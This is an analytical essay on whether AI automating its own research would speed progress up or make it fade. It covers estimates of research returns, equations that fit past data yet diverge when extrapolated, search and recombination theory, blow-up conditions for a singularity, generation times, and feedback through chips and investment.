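Researchers can often learn from smaller experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size is just as informative, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many. Yet Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The laboratory can run more experiments from the start, but their number still doesn't grow with the workforce. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

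### Gains that depend on scale

The history of language models suggests that size does matter. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a small modern model, removed improvements such as newer ways of encoding word order, and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform as well. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76 times.

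Researchers found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data adds another 3.7-fold gain, and improvements that help equally at every size add a 2.6-fold gain.

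Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two that depend on size make up 88% of the total. The gap to 22,000-fold could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters.

Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from using more computing power with an old invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that trains ever larger versions of one modern transformer. Its software efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

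The implication for r depends on how much hardware a laboratory has when growth stops. With very small training runs, the gain between 2012 and 2023 might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. A laboratory that had somehow owned the hardware of 2023 all along could have had the full 3,360-fold gain, but most of it would have come from one invention. Dividing the growth rates by the staff growth that Tadepalli uses gives a rough idea of the difference:

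| Gains on hardware fixed at the 2023 level | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,360-fold | 0.86 |
| Without the switch to transformers | 9.6-fold | 0.24 |
| Only those that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 0.10 |

The staff figures come mostly from later years, so the levels are only illustrative. But they suggest that r on fixed hardware depends heavily on whether researchers can find another invention as important as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power could make such inventions less useful and also harder to discover, because they can look unimpressive in small experiments.

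Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. If T is training computing power, suppose that:

AI capability = min(A, T) × T

Better software then raises capability only until A reaches T, so on fixed hardware capability stops rising at T², no matter how many researchers work on the software. Cunningham and colleagues don't think AI research is this rigid, but under this equation progress could look steady while hardware keeps growing and stall once it stops.

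### Sceptics who expect fading from the start

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about training AI models, expects the gains to fade for reasons that go beyond hardware. He accepts that AI will become central to building its successors, but thinks that repetition and wasted effort will grow as laboratories add agents and computing power, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He doubts that models can keep improving their successors, that each round will bring larger gains than the last, and that the process can run without losing efficiency.

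Lambert mainly argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks.

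An experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR is consistent with this argument. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they don't show how quickly returns fall in AI research as a whole.

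*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested more directly whether improvements build on one another. The researchers had an agent from an earlier round of self-improvement direct a new round, and compared it with the original agent over three 50-step runs each. The results varied too much to show that either agent was better at directing self-improvement, so Lambert's doubt about growing gains remains unresolved.

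Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a similar objection, that narrow targets produce only narrow gains. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and both turned out to be useful for much else. Patel argues that progress on a few measurable tasks can therefore make AI better in general. This is a good reply to that objection, but computing power was growing in both cases, so it doesn't show that the gains would continue without more computing power.

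Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop's strength appears to use the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but they calculate a much smaller gap themselves.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They assume an r of 1 and find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive after Claude models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4, so the effect would need to be a little less than twice as strong for the loop to sustain itself.

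Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Using those figures for the same 16 points widens the gap to between 3.5 and 7 times, much closer to Naam's. A higher r would narrow it again by lowering the threshold, which would fall from 15% to about 10% if r were 1.5. All these figures come from a time when people still did much of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each extra point to keep rising. The present strength of the loop is therefore weak evidence about what happens after full automation.

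Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. But Jones's equation implies this whenever β is positive, whether r is above or below 1.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 benchmark trends implied that AI could complete tasks nearly 27 hours long with 80% reliability. The estimate from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research.

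The charts are much weaker evidence about r because they show how task length changes over time, whereas r compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research input. Task length could rise slowly because returns to research are low, or because messy work requires a large gain in efficiency for each small gain in reliability.

The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of progress. A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index becomes an exponential curve if one defines capability as e raised to the power of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues do. They point out that the feedback loop is equally strong under either definition, so a straight or flat curve on one scale doesn't show that the loop is weak.

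### Getting by with less computing power

Gundlach and colleagues' own work shows how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They used models with fewer than 30 million parameters to calculate that the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at 2017 training budgets. An earlier estimate based on historical models was 60 times. AI researchers could run many small tests like these and save large runs for the most promising ideas.

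Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used relatively small models to work out how developers should divide a larger computing budget between model size and training data. Their rule called for too little data, and a better one appeared only in 2022. Later studies attributed the error to the small models, a failure to count some parameters, and poorly chosen training settings. More careful thinking might have caught the last two mistakes without more hardware, so this case partly supports each side.

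Another reply is that researchers favoured large models because computing power kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if growth stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, past gains that depended on scale would make progress on fixed hardware look harder than it is. But academics have worked with small budgets for years, and the gains at that scale were modest. An automated laboratory could put far more researchers on the problem, though nobody knows how many such methods remain.

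Better data may be the most promising source of further gains. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared data and model designs released between 2019 and 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training. Most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial training data. This is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who also found only small gains from changes to the transformer after 2017 and did not test data. Patel says the comparison cost at most about $100,000 in computing power, so at least some research on data is cheap. But the gains would continue on fixed hardware only if data that works well in small models also works well in the largest ones.

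Researchers could also make trained models cheaper to run. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, this creates a second feedback loop, because cheaper AI labour speeds up research on both training and running models. The second loop can make progress accelerate even if the first is too weak to do so alone. But it mainly supplies more labour, which would already be plentiful after automation. If labour and computing power are complements, the extra AI researchers would still be held back by the limited computing power available for experiments.

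## Equations that fit the past equally well but disagree about a thousandfold increase

The main views about what happens beyond the observed range correspond to different functional forms for the equation that links research input to progress. Several of these forms give almost the same answers over the modest changes in the historical data, but very different answers for a thousandfold increase in input. Ho and Whitfill would not be surprised if Jones's equation were badly wrong for inputs that grow by orders of magnitude in a few years.

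Two worked examples show how large the disagreement can be. They are illustrative calculations with round numbers, not published results.

### Constant returns and slowly falling returns

The first example uses accumulated research, meaning all the research done so far. Tadepalli integrates Jones's equation and shows that A^β grows with accumulated research, after subtracting for duplicated work. Software efficiency on a steady growth path is therefore proportional to accumulated research raised to the power r. If r stays at 1.2, each tenfold rise in accumulated research makes software about 16 times more efficient.

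Suppose instead that r is 1.2 today but falls by 0.12 with every order of magnitude of improvement in software. This is the kind of decline that Davidson and Houlden assume, with the limit ten orders of magnitude away. If E is accumulated research and both E and A equal 1 today, the two forms are:

constant r: log₁₀ A = 1.2 × log₁₀ E

falling r: log₁₀ A = 10 × (1 − E^(−0.052))

| Accumulated research compared with today | Software efficiency if r is constant | Software efficiency if r falls | Ratio between the two |
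|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1/251 | 1/516 | 2.1 |
| One tenth | 1/16 | 1/19 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 16 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | About 4,000 | About 1,050 | 3.8 |
| 1 million times | About 16 million | About 136,000 | 117 |

The two forms differ by a factor of about 2 at the point when accumulated research was a hundredth of today's. Existing measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference. In computer vision, the estimated doubling time is 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months, so the gain over ten years could be anywhere from about 28-fold to a billion-fold.

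Splitting the record in half would not help much to distinguish the equations either. In the falling form, r averages 1.44 over the first tenfold rise in accumulated research and 1.27 over the second. That difference of 0.16 is small compared with the interval Erdil and colleagues report for r in vision, which runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

After a further thousandfold rise in research inputs, software is about 4,000 times as efficient if r stays constant and 1,050 times as efficient if r falls. In the falling case, r drops below 1 much earlier, when software is about 46 times as efficient. The constant form gives about 67 times at that point, so the two forecasts are still fairly close when the change that matters most for a feedback loop happens.

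Fitting the past more closely can make the forecast worse. If returns had been falling in this way, a constant r of about 1.36 would match past gains to within about 21% at every point over the hundredfold rise in research inputs. Extrapolating it over the next thousandfold rise would give a gain of nearly 12,000-fold, about 11 times too high.

### A sudden surge in labour

The second example concerns effort at one moment. Labour grows while computing power stays fixed, the two inputs start with equal weights, and λ is 1 for simplicity. One form has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. The other has an elasticity of 0.83, which economists often write as ρ = −0.2. If labour rises L-fold, the pace of progress rises by these factors:

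elasticity 1: speed-up = L^0.5

elasticity 0.83: speed-up = (0.5 × L^(−0.2) + 0.5)^(−5)

| Rise in labour | Speed-up with elasticity 1 | Speed-up with elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 |
| 1 million-fold | 1,000 | 24 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 |

The leading laboratories have recently increased their staff about 2.3-fold a year. Even if computing power had not grown, the two equations' predictions after a year would have differed by only 2%, and nobody measures the pace of AI research that precisely. For a thousandfold increase in labour, the predictions differ by a factor of three. With an elasticity of 0.83, no amount of labour can speed up progress more than 32-fold. Forethought gives about the same figure, 30-fold, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs.

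That ceiling also depends on the starting weights. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of research spending at 59% to 75%. Using those shares as weights lowers the ceiling to 14 at 59% and to 4 at 75%. A 25% weight on computing power would raise it to about 1,000.

The ceiling also depends on when the weights were equal. When the elasticity is below 1, labour's weight rises as each researcher gets more computing power. If the weights had been equal when researchers had a tenth of the computing power they have now, which at recent growth rates was roughly five years ago, today's ceiling would be about 115 instead of 32.

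Whitfill and Wu had the same problem with real data. Their two versions of the equation disagreed about substitution, but both fit well, accounting for 86% and 98% of the variation. They point out that if raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change the estimated elasticity. The estimate changed greatly, which is evidence against the raw version, but their figures for research computing are too rough to establish the other one.

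### Why the exponent might be constant

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) presents an economic theory of research that can produce a constant exponent. It treats research as a search in which people draw techniques at random and use the best one found so far. How fast the best technique improves depends on how quickly very good techniques become rarer as quality rises.

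*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version, sets out the steps. After N draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/N, whatever the distribution of quality. Breakthroughs therefore become rarer as research accumulates, and research effort has to keep growing to produce them at a constant rate. A constant rate of breakthroughs makes technology grow by a constant percentage only if each breakthrough improves it by the same percentage on average, however good the technology already is.

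Kortum proves that this requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is proportional to x^(−k). The best of N draws then grows in proportion to N^(1/k). If every unit of research provides one draw, r stays constant at 1/k.

Other distributions give very different results. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives a general method, which is to find the quality that, after N draws, a new draw has only a 1/N chance of exceeding. For example, after N similar days, the chance that the next one is the hottest so far is about 1/N. The table applies the method to a search that grows a thousandfold, from a million draws to a billion.

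| Distribution of idea quality | How the best idea grows with N | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with k = 0.83 | N^1.2 | About 4,000-fold |
| Exponential | log N | 1.5-fold |
| Normal (the bell curve) | Square root of log N | About 1.2-fold |
| Bounded, such as uniform | Levels off at the maximum | Almost none |

A constant exponent therefore assumes that extremely good ideas remain fairly common far out in the tail, where nobody has searched. Jones finds it slightly uncomfortable to assume a Pareto distribution just to get growth. But the assumption is less strange if each new idea improves technology by some percentage, as Eth and Davidson assume for software. In that case, the quality of ideas has a Pareto distribution if its logarithm has an exponential distribution.

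An r above 1 is harder to explain with a single search. It requires k to be below 1, which makes the average quality of an idea infinite because rare, enormous successes dominate the average. Kortum excludes that case from his model and notes that econometric estimates of the equivalent exponent for industrial research are generally below 0.1.

But software has many parts that researchers can improve separately. If the gains in different parts multiply together, their exponents add up. Ten parts with a k of about 8.3 each would give a total r of 1.2 without any infinite averages. That r would fall if researchers ran out of ways to improve some of the parts.

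### Combining old ideas

Jones shows that growth can also continue without a Pareto distribution if new ideas are combinations of old ones, because testing enough combinations makes up for the scarcity of very good ones. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2^N possible recipes. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of 2^N, and so in proportion to N.

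Suppose that each unit of research adds one ingredient and tests it in every possible combination. If the quality of the combinations follows an exponential distribution, r is 1, which is exactly the threshold for a feedback loop. A normal distribution gives an r of 0.5. With a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, r keeps rising as research accumulates. Recombination can therefore explain a constant exponent, but its value still depends on the part of the tail that hasn't been observed.

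Researchers could not test every combination, because even 300 ingredients have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that they can immediately discard most bad ones, such as chicken ice cream (the economist George Akerlof's example), much as chess grandmasters ignore most lines of play. AI researchers would need similar judgement about software. If they had to run an experiment on every combination, each doubling of effort would let them add only one more ingredient, and the best recipe would again improve only with the logarithm of effort.

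Patents offer some evidence about which version is right. In Kortum's model, steady growth needs only a constant flow of patents, because each one brings a percentage improvement. Consistent with this, American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Jones argues that this rise fits recombination better, because under recombination the typical new idea is a small improvement and growth needs more and more of them.

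Changes in patent law explain part of the rise in patents, so Jones also counts "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified by analysing patent texts. Their annual number rose more than 20-fold over about a century, though unevenly, with a collapse during the Second World War and a surge after 1980. This is reasonable evidence against a constant flow of ideas in the economy, but it doesn't show what the tail of the distribution of ideas looks like for AI software.

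### A logarithmic response to more researchers

Search theory can also describe many researchers looking for the next improvement at the same time. Suppose the laboratory adopts only the best proposal, and the percentage gains from proposals have an exponential tail. For a large team, the growth rate of software is then roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If the laboratory could adopt every proposal, the growth rate would instead be proportional to the number of researchers, as it is when λ is 1.

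*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a logarithmic form for technology as a whole:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here S is the number of researchers and ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends on the unit used for S. If S counts individual people, as in the earlier example, a thousandfold rise from 1,000 researchers only doubles the pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead uses a unit for which a small increase has the same effect as in a power law with λ = 3/4.

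With that unit, 10% more researchers raise the pace by 7.1% in the logarithmic form and 7.4% in the power law. A thousandfold increase in researchers raises it about 6-fold in the logarithmic form and 178-fold in the power law. The ten-million-fold increase in one of the essay's scenarios raises it about 13-fold and 178,000-fold, respectively.

In the essay's main model, which combines the power law with rising difficulty, a ten-million-fold rise in research over a decade produces more than 300 years' worth of technological progress. With the logarithmic form and the same rise in research, even a century's worth in a decade no longer seems clear, according to the essay, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

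### What past data rule out

Research employment in the United States rose sixfold over four decades, as Kortum reports, while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. This rules out Romer's form (λ = 1 and β = 0), in which growth would also have risen sixfold. Jones adds that a search model could produce this form only with an extraordinarily heavy tail, which would imply much more inequality between firms than exists.

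The AI data are weaker even on this point. Given how fast the number of computer vision authors grew, Romer's equation implies that nearly half of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2022 came in the final year. Yearly measurements could rule that out, but a single ten-year average can't.

The same American figures are evidence against the logarithmic form if its initial response matches λ = 3/4 and difficulty never rises, because growth should then have more than doubled. They provide much less evidence about the version that counts individual people. If the number of researchers rose from 100,000 to 600,000, growth would rise by only 16% under that version, which would be hard to see in noisy productivity data.

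For AI, the record also rules out a model in which progress comes from a single search for the best idea, the distribution of idea quality has an exponential or thinner tail, and ideas are never combined. Vision software became about 10,000 times more efficient. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm of the number of ideas tried would have had to rise 10,000-fold, so even a search that began with ten ideas would have needed 10^10,000 of them.

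The data still allow a constant r, a slowly falling r, either elasticity in the surge example, a limit on parallel work that research hasn't yet reached, and a bounded distribution whose maximum is far enough away. They rule out some of the most extreme equations at both ends, but the remaining equations' predictions for a thousandfold increase still differ by a factor of three or more.

### What could separate the remaining forms

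To distinguish constant from falling returns, researchers need dated measurements over a much wider range of accumulated effort. In the falling form, r would average 1.72 over the first half of a 10,000-fold range and 1.36 over the second. That difference is more than twice the difference over a hundredfold range, but to detect it, researchers would still have to estimate r far more precisely than they have for vision.

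Measuring the elasticity of substitution requires a large change in the ratio of labour to computing power. Cutting a team's computing power to a hundredth would be just as informative as giving it a hundred times as many researchers. This is because doubling labour and computing power together doubles research input in both forms of the surge example, so only their ratio affects how well one replaces the other. After the cut, the team's progress would fall to 10% of its original pace with an elasticity of 1, and to 6% with an elasticity of 0.83. A tenfold cut would be less useful because progress would fall to 32% and 28%, and chance differences between teams could easily hide that gap.

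Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. This would remove one problem with the historical data, which is that the laboratories with the best prospects may also have bought the most computing power. But cutting computing power would not test Trammell's limit on parallel work. Testing that limit would require the experiment Trammell proposes, in which larger and larger groups of agents all have enough computing power.

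Automation could provide some of the missing variation if AI labour grows faster than the computing power available for experiments. To use that variation, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report such data.

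## How the choice of equation decides whether feedback explodes or fades

Once AI does the research, the equation that links research input to progress also determines how software efficiency changes over time. Under Jones's equation with fixed hardware, any r above 1 makes A infinite by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that under a slightly different equation, progress accelerates forever but A remains finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, draw the same distinction for the whole economy. They call a growth rate that rises without bound a "Type I growth explosion" and infinite output in finite time "Type II".

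### The test for reaching infinity

A feedback loop on fixed hardware has the general form:

dA/dt = f(A)

The left side is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, whereas Jones's equation gives the percentage growth rate. Climbing a small distance dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from today's level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

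A becomes infinite at a finite time t* if and only if the total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f must stay positive as A grows, since progress would otherwise stop. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the name "Osgood condition" for the opposite case, an infinite total, which rules out a singularity.

Three choices of f show how the test works:

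- If f(A) = kA, reaching a level A takes ln(A/A₀)/k. Every tenfold gain takes equally long, so infinity is never reached and growth is exponential.
- If f(A) = kA × ln A, reaching A takes ln(ln A / ln A₀)/k. In each period of 0.69/k, A rises to the square of its old value, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This "double exponential" growth accelerates forever, but the total time is still infinite.
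- If f(A) = kA^(1+ε), with ε (epsilon) above zero, the total time is 1/(kεA₀^ε). That is finite however small ε is.

If A's rate of increase is proportional to a power of A, growth is exponential when the exponent is exactly 1, and A becomes infinite in finite time when the exponent is even slightly higher. A rate proportional to A × ln A lies between these cases, because ln A eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of A. With that rate, A grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time.

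An exponent close to 1 postpones the singularity. Moravec (2003) calculated in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that, in suitable units, the singularity comes at time 1 with an exponent of 2 and at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1. In general, it comes at t* = 1/(g₀ε), where g₀ is the starting growth rate and ε is the exponent minus 1.

### Two equations that are hard to tell apart

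An equation that leads to a singularity can be hard to tell apart from one that leads only to acceleration. Suppose software efficiency, A, starts at 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the growth rate of A rises in proportion to A^0.1, which produces a singularity. If the growth rate is instead proportional to 1 + 0.1 × ln A, a version of the A × ln A equation, growth accelerates without a singularity. After a tenfold gain in software efficiency, the growth rate is 1.26 times its starting value under the first equation and 1.23 times under the second.

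| Gain in software efficiency | Months at a constant growth rate | Months with the logarithmic form | Months with the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 1 million-fold | 19.9 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| 1 trillion-fold | 39.9 | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| 10^100-fold | 332 | 45.9 | 14.4 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 14.4 |

The two accelerating forms differ by only about 5% in the time they take to produce a thousandfold gain, but one has a singularity in the fifteenth month and the other has none. Growth to any finite level of A takes a finite time, so whether there is a singularity depends entirely on how f behaves at levels of A far above those anyone has measured. The singularity comes from the choice of a power law, and an estimate of r = 1.2 adds no evidence for that choice.

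Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because r is unlikely to equal 1 exactly. Growth like A × ln A then looks even less likely, but Ord points out that this reasoning already assumes a power law. Ord suggests that the logarithmic form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

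*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a logarithmic response to more researchers, which also leads to this form. If the growth rate of A is proportional to ln(S), where S is the number of researchers, then dA/dt is proportional to A × ln(S). A thousandfold increase in researchers may only double the pace, but the feedback loop still accelerates if S rises with A.

Growth accelerates only if ideas get harder to find very slowly or not at all. With a difficulty exponent β, the growth rate is proportional to ln(S) × A^(−β), which rises only while ln(S) is below 1/β. This requires β to be below about 0.14 for a thousand researchers, and below about 0.06 for the 20 million in Chan and colleagues' central estimate. Davidson and Houlden's median for β is 0.25, so progress in this version would slow from the start. Ord likewise expects that duplication or rising difficulty could easily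 rule out double exponential growth in the continuous model.

### Ord's exponent and the paths it gives

Ord writes the power law as dA/dt = kA^r, using r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β. The conversion is:

Ord's exponent = 1 + β × (r − 1)

Both r and the exponent equal 1 at the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6, an r of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.1, and an r of 0.8 to an exponent of 0.85. If β is 1, the two are equal at every value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate a β of 1.01, which is close enough to 1 that their estimates put both r and the exponent at about 1.39, making the two easy to confuse.

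The table puts several of the competing views into this form. Except where it gives other values, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

| Assumption about research | f(A) at high levels of A | Path over time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's equation, r = 1.2 | A^1.1 | Infinite by a definite date |
| Logarithmic response, β = 0 | A × ln A | Double exponential |
| Jones's equation, β = 0.6, r = 1 | A | Exponential |
| Jones's equation, β = 0.75, r = 0.8 | A^0.85 | Proportional to t^6.7 |
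| Parallelization limit that rises 1.41-fold per doubling of A | A^0.8 | Proportional to t^5 |
| Labour and computing power are complements | A^0.5 | Proportional to t^2 |
| Software has an effective limit | Falls to zero | Levels off |

In every fading case except the last row, which has a ceiling, software keeps improving without limit even though its percentage growth rate falls. For example, if A is proportional to the fifth power of time, doubling the elapsed time multiplies A by 32.

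### Infinity on one scale and not on another

Software efficiency can be measured naturally by the number of AI researchers that given hardware can run, but intelligence has no natural unit. A post on Princeton's CITP Blog suggests that designing better machines may be like playing chess, where exponentially better inputs have produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows barely faster than linearly.

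Chess ratings, however, are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. If machine intelligence is measured on that basic scale, the same path is slightly faster than exponential, but it has no singularity on either scale. Ord shows that, in general, taking logarithms can turn accelerating growth into steady growth but can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too.

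The exception is a measure that can become infinite when performance is perfect. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, would be infinite if the AI never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it did poorly at other work. An infinite time horizon would therefore not be evidence of unlimited intelligence.

### Progress that comes in generations

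A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement instantly produced better AI researchers. In practice, a laboratory has to develop a new system before that system can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It might be seconds for an agent that redesigns its own scaffolding, months for a better pre-training method, and decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology.

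If A_n is software efficiency after n rounds, the equation becomes:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite no matter how quickly the gains grow. For example, f(A) = A² produces a singularity in continuous time but only double exponential growth in discrete steps.

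The effect can be large well before infinity. In the worked example's loop with r = 1.2, the continuous equation reaches infinity in the fifteenth month. If the AI researchers instead benefit from better software only when a new generation arrives, then by the end of that month software has improved about 2.5 million-fold with one-month generations and about 7,700-fold with three-month generations.

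A singularity is possible again if each generation takes less time than the last. Ord proves that it then requires two conditions, and that these are enough:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains add up to infinity, so software efficiency eventually passes every finite level. This is the boundlessness condition.

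In a model published in 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computer speed in the model becomes infinite.

Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how quickly successive rounds get shorter than on how much each round achieves. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and A becomes infinite by then even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

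Forecasters usually track doubling time, which depends on both how long each round of improvement takes (the generation time) and how large its gain is. If generation time stays fixed, doubling time can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. Rising growth rates are not enough to produce one either. If software became 10% more efficient in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as efficient after a year, but its efficiency would still be finite at every future date.

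### How short a generation could become

Training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow the feedback loop. Its median assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. A laboratory that also wants to halve its training time can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The loop still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about six doublings of software.

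Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software would double the pace without retraining, it would take two doublings with retraining. Retraining also matters more if full automation arrives suddenly, before laboratories have shortened their training runs. In a simple spreadsheet model, software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days and about 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

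The calculation with six doublings assumes that laboratories can keep shortening training runs by splitting the work among more chips. Ord thinks every kind of feedback loop will probably reach a minimum generation time. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding or cheaper ways to run a trained model, don't require retraining and can spread much faster. But Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

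If generation time reaches a minimum and each round still multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than before. Ord describes the whole path as exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as AI shortens the loop, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off near some limit. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

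Progress could still be dangerously fast without a singularity. If each generation took three months and made software ten times as efficient, its efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year. Ord also describes a case in which automation makes progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, so that a decade's worth of progress takes a year. For anyone preparing for the first year after automation, that speedup may matter more than whether the equation has a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

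### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The acceleration could continue despite low returns in software if better AI also improved computer chips. Davidson and colleagues model linked research sectors and find that explosive growth requires that technological feedback between sectors and economic feedback from rising output together outweigh diminishing returns.

A simplified version with two sectors shows how the technological part works. Suppose that the amount of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power that a fixed budget can buy. AI performs a share s of software research tasks and a share h of hardware research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Each doubling of AI labour then leads to s × r(software) doublings of software efficiency and h × r(hardware) doublings of computing power. Both add to AI labour, so progress accelerates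 if:

s × r(software) + h × r(hardware) > 1

With an r of 0.8, progress slows if only software research is fully automated. But Davidson's earlier estimate of r for graphics chips was about 5, so also automating just 5% of hardware research would raise the sum from 0.8 to 1.05, and progress would speed up. If the true value for chips is 3, the sum is 0.95 and progress still slows.

The economic part works through investment. Better technology raises output, some of which pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a condition for this feedback to be explosive, with a proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that applies the same blow-up test. Suppose each doubling of technology leads to x doublings of the stock of machines, and each doubling of machines leads to y doublings of technology. Growth is explosive if x × y is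 above 1. Wear and tear on the machines doesn't change this threshold.

For example, if r is 0.8 and machines do 90% of research tasks, y is 0.72. If machines also do a third of the tasks in producing goods, x is 1.5 in this model. The product is 1.08, enough for an explosion even though r is below 1. For the American economy as a whole, r is about 0.27, so even if machines did all research, they would also have to do about 73% of the tasks in producing goods to cause an explosion.

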